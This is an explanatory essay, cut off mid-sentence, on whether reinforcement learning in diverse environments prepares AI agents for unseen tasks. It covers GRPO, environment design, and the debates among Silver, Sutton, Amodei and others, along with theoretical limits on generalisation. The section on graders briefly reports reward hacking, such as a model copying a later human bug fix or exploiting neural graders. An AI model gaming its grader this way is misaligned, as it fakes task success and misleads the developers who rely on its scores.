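# Can reinforcement learning in general environments prepare AI agents for tasks no human has seen?

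## What the claim says and what counts as an unseen task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring actions more likely. For decades, the method's best-known successes came in closed settings with an obvious score, such as backgammon, Go and video games. Since about 2024, AI companies have also applied it at scale to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, training them on mathematics problems, programming jobs and office work.

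That change came with a claim about generality. A Go program learns Go, but a language model that practises on thousands of different jobs might learn something that carries over to jobs outside its training. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that training on a few specialised environments gives brittle skills, while training across thousands of diverse ones will give models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Their company builds such environments, so they have a commercial interest in being right. Silver and Sutton (2025) go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where they expect agents that learn mainly from their own experience to make discoveries outside existing human knowledge.

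These are different claims, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. Telling them apart takes some machinery.

### The training loop

An environment is the world an agent acts in during training. It determines what the agent can observe, what it can do, and how its actions change that world. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation, sometimes with a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

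The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. In the notation of Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it is a tuple

$$M = (S, A, R, T, p)$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $R(s,a,s')$ the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, $T(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability of that move, and $p(s_0)$ the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For an attempt, or episode, of $H$ steps, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

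$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Most agents see only part of the state. A coding agent, for example, sees the output of its last command but not the whole disk, so a useful policy has to use the history of the episode as well as the latest observation.

A single process of this kind describes only one task, so it cannot describe new ones. The contextual version adds a set of contexts $C$ and a probability distribution $p(c)$ over them. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context $c$ and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context determines the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and what the agent can observe. The agent may or may not see $c$ itself. In Kirk and colleagues' example of medical treatment, the patient is the context. A doctor learns part of it from the notes and the rest from how the patient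 responds.

Generalisation can be defined exactly as an agent's expected reward on one set of contexts after training only on another. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, the context is the random seed that generates a level. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and test it on the full range of levels. They often also report the generalisation gap, which is training reward minus test reward. The gap is misleading on its own because an agent that acts at random will usually have a gap of about zero.

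This formalism does not guarantee generalisation. As Kirk and colleagues point out, it is easy to construct a contextual process in which nothing the agent learns from the training contexts helps with the test contexts. The claim about general environments therefore rests partly on an empirical assumption that the tasks people care about share enough structure for practice on some to help with others.

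### How a language model learns from a group of attempts

When the agent is a language model, the state is text and so is the action: a command, a call to a tool, a final answer. Many of these environments return only a pass or a fail at the end of the episode. The most widely known way to learn from such sparse rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average score as the yardstick. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, its advantage is

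$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The update then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two of them pass the tests. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages sum to zero, so the update shifts probability from the failures towards the successes. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about $+2.65$, because rarer successes get larger advantages. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025)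 tries to fix this weakness.

Two further terms keep the updates small. One caps the benefit of changing an action's probability too far in a single update, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

For tasks with many steps, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same advantage to every action in an attempt. This is crude because an agent that reads ten irrelevant files before it finds the bug is reinforced equally for the reading and the fix, and only averaging over many groups separates the two. The arithmetic also means that a model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from pass-or-fail grading of that task, so it can learn to solve problems beyond its present reach only by training on problems it can sometimes solve.

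The method can still improve a model a lot. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 updates. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. They supplied no worked solutions at this stage. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

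### Environments, tasks and graders

A task is a goal inside an environment and a way of scoring attempts at it. The grader, which does the scoring, can be a program, another model or a person. Barber and Denain give several examples in a January 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, which drew on interviews with people who build and use environments. In one, the environment contains a code repository frozen at a version where some tests fail, along with an operating system and programming tools. The task is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests. In another, the environment is a clone of Excel. A task might be to turn raw sales data into a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution.

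An environment is general when it can host very many different tasks. The spreadsheet clone might support hundreds, but an individual code repository is narrow because builders often set it up for just one. The computer it runs on is general, since a machine with files, a command line and the ability to run programs can host most work that people do on a screen. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) uses this generality to train models inside a computer on general-purpose tasks instead of software engineering alone.

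An environment is high-value when its tasks resemble work people pay for or discoveries they want. Value is separate from generality. A replica of one airline's booking page is valuable but narrow. DeepMind's XLand, the 3D simulated world of *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), has an enormous variety of games, but nobody would pay an agent to play them.

Graders are imperfect, and agents can exploit their flaws to get a high reward without doing what the task's designer wanted, which is called reward hacking. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a model that might "fix" a bug by looking up a later version of the project that already contains the human repair. Guo and colleagues avoided neural-network graders for reasoning problems because they had seen models exploit such graders during large-scale training. A high score on an unfamiliar task may also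 come from reward hacking, which makes generalisation hard to measure. Even a score earned without hacking doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing. An agent can keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing a different goal from the intended one, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

### Four degrees of novelty

Taken literally, "a task no human has seen" is an easy standard to meet, because nobody has looked at most of the levels that Procgen can generate. This section therefore separates four degrees of novelty.

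1. A new instance of a known task: another level of the same game, or another bug of a familiar kind.
2. A new task in a known environment: the spreadsheet program stays the same, but the job changes from building a pivot table to reconciling two ledgers.
3. An environment with new rules: different tools, different consequences of using them, or different feedback.
4. A task no person has posed or solved: an open conjecture, or a material stronger than any that exists.

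Even new instances vary in difficulty. A test can use conditions inside the range of training, conditions outside it, or familiar conditions in combinations that never occurred in training. Kirk and colleagues call the last kind combinatorial interpolation. An example is testing an agent on a slippery floor in strong gravity when it has practised with each but never with both at once.

The line between a new task and a new environment matters more for the claim, and Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, offer a formal way to draw it. They describe an environment $E$ by what the agent can detect of it:

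$$K_E(o', y \mid h, a)$$

This is the probability of seeing observation $o'$ and feedback $y$ after taking action $a$ with history $h$. A new environment changes $K_E$, while a new task keeps $K_E$ the same and changes the goal, the constraints, the starting conditions or the success check. To compare two environments, we imagine running every policy from a chosen class of probes in both and take the largest difference between the records from the two environments. If that difference is zero, the environments are equivalent under those probes, even if their code differs.

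A difference of zero is useful because it rules out environments that are new only in their internal workings. A positive difference is less informative. Renaming every button in a program changes the observations and so produces a positive difference, but few people would call the result a new world. Deciding whether two sets of rules differ in a way that matters still takes judgement.

Other work draws the boundary elsewhere. Liu and colleagues count a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as staying in the same domain, and use "cross-domain" only for larger changes, such as from shopping to mathematics. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats an environment as unseen when the background knowledge, the observations and the available actions change, so a new shopping site could arguably count as unseen. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based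 Agents* (2025) defines a generalisable agent as one that keeps performing well across unfamiliar instructions, tasks, environments or domains, which groups the first three degrees together. A claim that reinforcement learning "generalises" can therefore refer to very different degrees of novelty. Liu and colleagues observe that much of the published evidence concerns new cases within a familiar domain.

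A task that no person has solved may not be very new to the agent, so it does not necessarily belong at the far end of this scale. A program that checks formal proofs applies the same rules to a theorem from 1850 and to an open conjecture. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. An agent like that can reach results that are new to people without leaving its training environment. Conversely, an agent can fail in an office program that millions of people use every day because it has never encountered the menus.

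Unseen tasks are harder to identify for language models, because these models are trained on a large part of the internet before reinforcement learning begins. That text may describe an environment in detail even if the environment is absent from the reinforcement learning, and an experimenter can rarely be sure that it doesn't.

### Success at first sight, adaptation and further training

How an agent succeeds on a new task matters as much as how new the task is. Zero-shot success means success without practice or further training on the task. Adaptation within an attempt means the agent starts out wrong, notices, and changes course before the attempt ends, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Further training means the weights change through practice on the new task.

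Kirk and colleagues count a result as zero-shot even if the agent adapts within an episode, provided that nothing carries over to a second one. This matters little for a game that lasts a minute, but a coding agent can run a test suite fifty times in one attempt and revise its work after each failure, which is effectively practice. Whether a result looks like insight or learning then depends on where the experimenter ends the episode. Silver and Sutton count adaptation to feedback as reinforcement learning whether or not the weights change. The XLand work reported zero-shot results on held-out tasks and, separately, how quickly its agents learned more distant tasks with extra training.

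The claim's defenders mostly mean that models will adapt to unseen tasks. Barnett and colleagues predict models that adapt quickly to new tasks, which is easier than getting them right on the first attempt. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that models are already very good at learning within a long context. He also said that Anthropic builds environments to get generalisation, not to teach every skill individually.

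### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the claim is that reinforcement learning across many varied environments makes a model perform better in environments with new rules than the same model would without that training. The comparison is essential because a capable model will succeed at some unfamiliar tasks anyway, using what it learned from its training text.

The natural test is to hold the starting model fixed, increase the variety of training environments, and measure success in environments whose rules differ from all of them. If success stayed flat or fell as variety increased, that would count against the weak form. Liu and colleagues saw a similar decline in preliminary experiments, where scores in unseen environments dropped as scores in the training environment rose. But their main study trains on one environment at a time, so it mostly shows the effects of narrow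 training, which the claim's defenders already concede.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports a more telling kind of failure, which appeared when the rules of tool use changed after training. When the change was local, such as an updated calculation rule, agents trained with reinforcement learning coped better than agents trained to imitate examples. When the change reversed the order in which two tools depend on each other, both kinds of agent did far worse. They often followed the old order even though the documentation stated the new one. If failures like this persisted as the variety of training environments grew, they would be strong evidence against the weak form of the claim.

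The strong form of the claim is that such training lets agents solve valuable problems no person has solved, using methods they did not learn from human solutions. Silver and Sutton hold something close to this, provided that agents learn from grounded rewards, meaning measured consequences in the world. They argue that if a human judge scores ideas in advance, the agent is limited to ideas the judge can appreciate. Barnett and colleagues make a weaker claim. They expect their preferred kind of training, in which models rebuild existing software, to produce systems that still lack the open-ended abilities of people. Amodei still has some doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars.

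An AI system's solution to an open problem does not by itself confirm the strong form. The solution may combine known human techniques or come from an environment that engineers built around that one problem, or the same model might have found it without the training, given enough attempts. The strong form would lose support if careful comparisons repeatedly showed that one of these explanations was sufficient, or if broader training kept raising scores on problems with known answers but not the success rate on unsolved ones.

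## Arguments for and against learning beyond human knowledge

Silver and Sutton make the best-known case for the strong form of the claim, and both now have a commercial interest in it. Silver co-founded Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up valued at $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. In July 2026, Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, which works on agents that never stop learning.

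### Why experience might go further than human data

They first argue that AI companies have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, programming and science. They add that no amount of human data contains a theorem nobody has proved.

The claim about supply looked weaker a year later, when Amodei told Patel that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was still producing gains. The point about unproved theorems doesn't depend on supply, but it proves less than it seems to, because a result nobody has recorded can still follow from recorded ones. For instance, half of an answer may be known in one field and half in another. A model trained on text from both fields might find the whole answer without any new experience.

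Silver and Sutton's next premise is that human judges limit an agent's performance when they score its ideas before those ideas are tried. They compare an expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it to someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted. Both give human feedback, but only the eater's is based on the result of following the recipe. They extend the argument to agents that learn to reason from people. An agent trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these explanations by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think agents will have to do the same.

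This seems right, but the cap is set by what the judge can recognise, which is often more than the judge could produce. Many mathematicians, for example, can check a proof they would never have found. The cap matters most when work can be judged only by its outcome, as with a drug or a business plan.

Finally, they argue that the data an agent gets from experience improves as the agent does. As a model gets better, it has less to learn from a fixed dataset. An agent that acts produces its own data, and a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would. Their examples include AlphaProof and AlphaZero. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing itself and found strategies that changed how people play.

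In both cases, though, a computer can run the rules exactly, millions of times, with little compute. Silver and Sutton concede that the older game-playing agents never progressed to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards. They hope to combine the breadth that language models got from text with the capacity for discovery that AlphaZero got from play. They also concede that physical experience is slow, since a drug trial can't finish overnight, but count this as a possible safety benefit because it would slow AI self-improvement. The slowness of physical experience also leaves their third premise much better supported for proofs and programs than for medicine.

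### Is reward enough?

This argument builds on the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which Silver and Sutton proposed in 2021 with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. The hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal may demand many skills in a complex environment. For example, an agent rewarded only for a shop's profit would have to learn about prices, stock, suppliers and customers.

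AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, introduces the hypothesis as the idea that maximising reward may be enough to understand intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, also treat it as a basis for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. They reject the assumption that a single number can serve as the reward. Using one number forces a designer to decide in advance how to weigh speed against safety.

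For unseen tasks, the bigger gap in the hypothesis is that a "complex" environment may not demand many different skills. Go has more possible positions than anyone could list, yet rewarding a program for winning taught it only to play Go. The hypothesis needs environments that demand many different skills, but it doesn't establish how common those are or whether a practical learning algorithm would ever learn the skills.

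### Easy paths and hard paths

AI safety researchers use the term "easy paths hypothesis" for the view that many environments would lead a learning agent to general intelligence. The "hard paths hypothesis" is that such environments are rare, even among elaborate ones made up of many separate tasks.

To count as an easy path, an environment must let a generally intelligent agent score much higher than a narrow specialist. Training must also be able to produce such an agent through small changes that each improve the score. An environment could reward general intelligence highly and still leave every agent stuck on a narrow strategy that no small change improves.

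The history of AI gives the hard paths hypothesis some support. Researchers once expected that mastering chess would take general intelligence, and later had similar hopes for Go and StarCraft. Each time, they got a system that was good at the game and nothing else. Training scores an agent only on the tasks it is given, so it doesn't directly reward skill on other tasks. Large neural networks can also memorise a lot, even random feedback.

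Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because nobody designed our ancestors' environment to produce mathematicians. But there is a selection effect. Only a species that has become intelligent can ask how it happened, so anyone who asks will find that their own environment was sufficient. Let $O$ be the observation "my species became intelligent", made by someone able to make it. Then

$$P(O \mid \text{easy}) = P(O \mid \text{hard}) = 1$$

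and $O$ can't favour either hypothesis. Our existence proves that at least one path exists and leaves open how many there are. (This depends on how one reasons about observers. A rival rule favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, and it would count our existence in favour of easy paths.)

A thought experiment tries to get around the selection effect. It imagines that another species had as many neurons as a human, with no added weight or energy use, but kept its current body and then evolved for a hundred million years. If easy paths are common, many species given this change should end up doing science. Defenders of hard paths expect that few would, because most animals live too solitary a life for language to be useful, or have no limbs suited to general tool use. The thought experiment relies on intuition rather than data. It also doesn't fully avoid the selection effect, since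 other animals share much of our ancestry and may share whatever made science possible for humans.

One reply to the hard paths view is that environments were never the bottleneck. It's true that the lack of a good simulator never kept anyone from solving Go. But progress inside existing environments doesn't show whether the same algorithms would have gone further in a different one.

A better reply is that a model trained on text skips a problem evolution faced with language. Speaking and listening are each useless without the other, so it was hard for either to evolve first. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned only to predict the next word and could do a wide range of tasks. Some researchers who had taken hard paths seriously put more weight on the view that designing the environment won't be too difficult, and shortened their forecasts. It was still unclear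 whether predicting text would ever produce reasoning. Reinforcement learning has since improved models' reasoning a lot, as the jump in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's competition scores shows.

GPT-3 is good evidence that a model can easily gain general abilities by learning from text written by people, who were already intelligent. The writers had to reason to produce that text, so a model predicts it better by picking up some of their reasoning. Ten thousand spreadsheet tasks may not reward general reasoning in the same way, and the case for broad reinforcement learning depends on whether they do.

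### The analogy with text

Amodei argues that skills learned through reinforcement learning do carry over to new tasks, based on the early GPT models, whose development he saw firsthand. OpenAI's GPT-1 trained on about a billion words of mostly literary text, and getting better at that text didn't help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 trained on pages linked from Reddit and began to generalise. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. He told Patel that reinforcement learning is following the same course. Companies began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other kinds of task.

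He sees this as one case of a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. The hypothesis holds that clever techniques matter little and that results depend mainly on computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at scale. Such objectives include predicting text and reaching a goal.

Barnett and colleagues, who build environments at Mechanize, compare reinforcement learning today to language modelling before GPT-3. Back then, researchers pre-trained a model on general text and then trained it again for each specific task. GPT-3 often beat those specialised models after seeing just a few examples in its prompt. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning still produces specialised models, and that moving beyond this will require training on tasks that would take people on the order of 10,000 years in total.

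Amodei's main quantitative evidence is that scores rise log-linearly with training, on competition problems and on a wide variety of other tasks. Log-linear means roughly

$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log(\text{training})$$

so if ten times the training takes a model from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% takes ten times more again. That is a regular trend, but it describes tasks the model is training on, and the analogy is about tasks it isn't. On those, Amodei says that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He gave no figures.

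### Where the analogy breaks

The obvious difference between pre-training text and graded tasks is that people had already written the text for their own reasons and a company only had to collect it, while somebody has to build the tasks. Barnett and colleagues make this point too, and ask the reader to imagine writing an entire training corpus by hand before each pre-training run.

To solve the supply problem, they propose what they call replication training. The model gets a detailed specification of an existing piece of software and has to write a program that behaves identically, starting with simple command-line tools and moving up to websites and games. Software, like text, is already plentiful, but writing thorough tests is still hard, and they admit that exact copying is an artificial task. The method also relies on work that people have already done, and a model gets no extra credit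 for a better design than the original. Replication training might therefore produce very capable engineers, but it has no direct way of rewarding them for going beyond human knowledge.

Silver and Sutton would instead take tasks from the real world, where signals such as costs, error rates, exam results, sales and energy use already exist. Someone still has to decide which signal represents which goal. Many of these signals also arrive slowly, and an agent can't replay a year of sales a million times to learn from it.

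Reinforcement learning also provides much less feedback than pre-training. A model that predicts text gets a correction at every word, while an agent may take hundreds of actions to get a pass-or-fail grade, which carries at most one bit of information. Generalisation was also easier to test in pre-training. Amodei describes measuring how well GPT-1 predicted many kinds of text it hadn't trained on, which takes no new graders. In reinforcement learning, every new kind of task needs a grader before anyone can measure transfer to it.

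This may be part of why the public evidence is so poor. Patel (2025) complains in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people use the prestige of pre-training's well-measured trends to justify forecasts for reinforcement learning, which has no well-fitted public trend. He cites Toby Ord's estimate, pieced together from OpenAI's benchmark charts, that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. The estimate uses few data points and 2025 methods, so it is weak evidence for any particular multiple.

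Even if the analogy with language models were perfect, it would mostly support the weak form of the claim. Training on broad text gave those models human breadth. If broad reinforcement learning does the same for action, we should expect agents that adapt quickly to unfamiliar work. Expecting discoveries beyond human knowledge also requires Silver and Sutton's argument, which is about the source of the reward rather than the variety of tasks.

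### Which kind of breadth

Zhang and colleagues try to define the vague term "broad" more precisely. They distinguish three things a company might add to training: new tasks, new environments, and more trajectories, which are records of attempts at the same tasks. They argue that an agent learns to cope with new rules only by training on new rules.

They write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi, L}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}\big[J_E(\pi, L; K)\big]$$

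Here $\pi$ is the policy, $L$ is the rule by which the agent updates itself from experience, and $J_E$ is its score in environment $E$ after $K$ steps of adaptation. Training on one environment $E_0$ maximises a different quantity, the score in $E_0$. To measure the mismatch, they average the absolute difference between the agent's performance $V(E)$ in other environments and its performance at home:

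$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}\big[\,|V(E) - V(E_0)|\,\big]$$

The absolute value in $\Delta$ keeps gains and losses from cancelling out. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time in its home environment, 90% in a second environment and 30% in a third. The signed differences from the home environment add up to zero, but $\Delta$ is 0.3.

The algebra shows that two objectives differ, but not that training on varied rules works, and Zhang and colleagues present their thesis as a position to argue for. They largely agree with the other side that more tasks in the same software may be enough if the software an agent will use never changes. Another objection is that agents will learn the quirks of synthetic environments and nothing that transfers. Zhang and colleagues reply that researchers studying adaptation need to vary one rule at a time and repeat the trial, which real platforms rarely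 allow.

Amodei's progression from competitions to code to "many other tasks" includes both new tasks and new rules. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the balance between the two matters more than their total.

### Learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel raises a more basic objection. Companies are paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, but people don't practise on every program they might one day need. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

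Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist who had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small job. Work is full of such jobs, and people are valuable because they can learn them from a few words of feedback.

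A commenter on the essay pointed out that rehearsing a great many different jobs might itself teach a model to learn on the job, a possibility the dilemma leaves out. An agent that has had to work out how to use thousands of unfamiliar tools may get good at working out new ones, keeping notes as it goes. The commenter added that a large group of AI agents could notice a missing skill, build environments for it and train on them. Such a group might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn faster, because so many copies would be collecting it. This wouldn't work for a skill like winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times in parallel.

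Patel put the question to Amodei using the example of a video editor who spends six months learning an employer's taste. Amodei answered that an agent with full control of a computer could read the history of past edits, look at how audiences reacted, and ask questions. He pointed to coding agents, which learn an unfamiliar codebase by reading it, while a new employee might need months. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is already written down in the codebase. Amodei took that as support for his view, since it shows that reading can replace months on the job when the material is written down.

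Both sides may be right. A model can learn within its context only from the information that gets into it, and in many jobs nobody writes the important things down. If training in these environments teaches general adaptability, companies should need fewer new environments for each new tool as their models improve.

Ashvin Nair doubts that reinforcement learning teaches models much beyond their training tasks. Nair worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 before joining Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own models. In the Latent Space interview *State of RL/Reasoning* (2025), he described reinforcement learning as a peculiar tool that can make a model the best in the world at its training tasks but generalises only somewhat beyond them. In 2022 he would have taken a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, as a sign that AI was solved,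 but most programming jobs still needed people after models reached that level.

Nair concludes that if the gains stay near the training tasks, companies should bring economically useful work into training and design products that give the model all the information it needs. Latent Space cites Cursor's code-completion feature, whose model is updated every two hours from real use. This is also Cursor's business strategy, so Nair has a stake in the argument, as Mechanize does on the opposite side. He isn't entirely against broad training, and said that a company with data from every field would probably benefit from training on all of it and would get some transfer between fields. He and Amodei seem to disagree about how much transfer there is, which has to be settled by measurement rather than by an insider's impression from late 2025.

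### Sutton against synthetic worlds

Sutton is critical of building such environments. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his Oak Lab co-founder Khurram Javed, he calls synthetic data "a big mistake". His reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents. On this view, any simulation is tiny compared with the world, and whatever an agent learns will be a rough approximation that needs constant correction. So Sutton wants an agent's weights to keep changing as long as it runs.

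Javed objects that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good, and he asks who would do it if the engineers at the big AI companies all went on holiday. To train a drone that navigates by echo, as a bat does, a company would first have to hire experts who understand echolocation well enough to simulate it. On this view, the knowledge of the people who build the environments still limits what agents can learn.

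The interviewer raised self-driving cars, which some companies have trained largely in simulation with good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers kept comparing the simulation with real roads and fixing it. That is a fair point about cost, but it implies that the method can work. The holiday test may not stay valid for long. Amodei said in February 2026 that models were writing at least 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, and if they also learn to design and check environments, the method will need less human work. Sutton's objection would still apply, because a simulated world written by a model is still small.

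This argument also weakens one of his earlier examples. Silver and Sutton suggested that an agent looking for stronger materials could take its reward from a materials simulator. By the 2026 argument, the agent would learn about the simulator rather than about real materials, and some of its best discoveries might look strong only because of errors in the program. This problem hardly arises in mathematics, because a proof checker doesn't approximate anything.

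Javed does see a use for simulation if the agent builds the simulator from its own experience and corrects it when it is wrong. Sutton has a similar design called OaK ("options and knowledge"), in which the agent sets its own sub-problems and learns skills by solving them. He presented it in Shanghai in July 2026. Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports him saying that nobody can fully build it yet and that AGI might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

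## What mathematical results allow and rule out

Training doesn't help when new tasks share no structure with the training tasks. Suppose a trained agent enters a new environment where it must pick one lever from each of three pairs, and only one lever in each pair gives a reward. If all eight possible arrangements are equally likely whatever the agent saw in training, every strategy gets an average of 1.5 pairs right. Feedback doesn't help either, because learning which lever gave a reward in the first pair leaves the other two pairs as uncertain as before.

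Under the no-free-lunch theorem discussed in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), no learning algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible data set. This average gives pure noise the same weight as data with regular patterns. If the world has simple patterns, an agent that expects them can do better than chance. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some search methods beat others when simpler problems get more weight and the search space is large enough, though the advantage may be small.

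Worst-case versions of these results don't depend on averaging. A textbook theorem in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) implies that for any learner, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the learner has at least a 10% chance of getting at least 10% of cases wrong. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) shows that every learner fails at some tasks where other learners succeed. These results don't refute the claim that training in general environments can prepare agents for new tasks, but they raise the question of how much structure the training tasks and new tasks must share.

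### How much shared structure is enough

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, study environments drawn from a fixed distribution. The environments have the same states and actions, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. A classical result called the simulation lemma covers environments that are nearly identical. If rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ at each step, and the transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$, then the score $V$ of any policy $\pi$ differs between two environments by at most

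$$|V_{M_1}(\pi) - V_{M_2}(\pi)| \le \xi_r H + \xi_{tr} H$$

If two environments have identical transitions and episodes of 100 steps, a reward difference of 0.0001 per step changes a policy's score by at most 0.01, so an agent can train in one and work in the other. If the rewards differ by 0.01 per step, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because it covers the whole range of scores.

Malik and colleagues prove that learning can become extremely hard at that point. They construct a family of environments with identical, deterministic transitions. Each environment is easy to solve by itself, and a single policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state. Even so, finding a policy whose average score comes within 0.25 of the best simple (linear) policy can take on the order of

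$$\min\{|A|^H,\; 2^d\}$$

queries, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the number of features that describe a state and action. The construction hides the shared policy among the branches of a tree. With two actions and 50 steps, the tree has about $10^{15}$ branches. Letting the agent practise in the new environment doesn't remove the problem. Training that makes it substantially faster there than an agent starting from scratch can also take exponentially many queries.

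A stronger condition makes the problem tractable. The shared policy must be near-optimal from every state, including states that an agent reaches only by making a mistake. Malik and colleagues then give an algorithm that builds a plan one action at a time. At each step it samples $n$ environments, tries every action in each, estimates the best score still achievable afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. If those estimates and the shared policy are exact, the plan loses at most $\epsilon$ on average, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when

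$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2H|A|}{\delta}$$

For two actions, 50 steps, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 2.1 million environments per step and 100 million in total, far below $10^{15}$. The averaging works because one policy achieves the best score in every environment. Without such a policy, an action could look good because each environment offers some good continuation, even if no single policy follows all of these continuations.

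The hardness result concerns the worst case, and office software is probably much easier than a tree designed to hide its answer. But the positive result is also narrow, and Malik and colleagues call its setting a toy. It requires identical transitions, so it covers new tasks in a known environment but not new rules. Generalizing to new rules requires some other kind of structure. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) studies physical systems whose equations stay the same while a parameter such as friction or mass changes. Software rarely varies this way, since two companies' accounting programs, for example, differ by more than a single number.

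### Why an unfamiliar environment is partly hidden

Even new levels of a familiar game create a problem that ordinary training does not address. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Every zoo provides a map showing where they are. The robot can also look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. It learns to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so it has no reason to use the windows. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

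Strictly speaking, nothing in the new zoo is hidden, because the map contains the answer. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues treat this missing knowledge as a hidden part of the state. Given training data $D$, let $P(M \mid D)$ be the probability that $M$ is the true environment. They define an "epistemic POMDP", where POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which the agent doesn't see the full state. Each episode begins by drawing an environment $M$ from $P(M \mid D)$ without revealing it to the agent. They prove that a policy's score in this problem equals its expected score in the real test:

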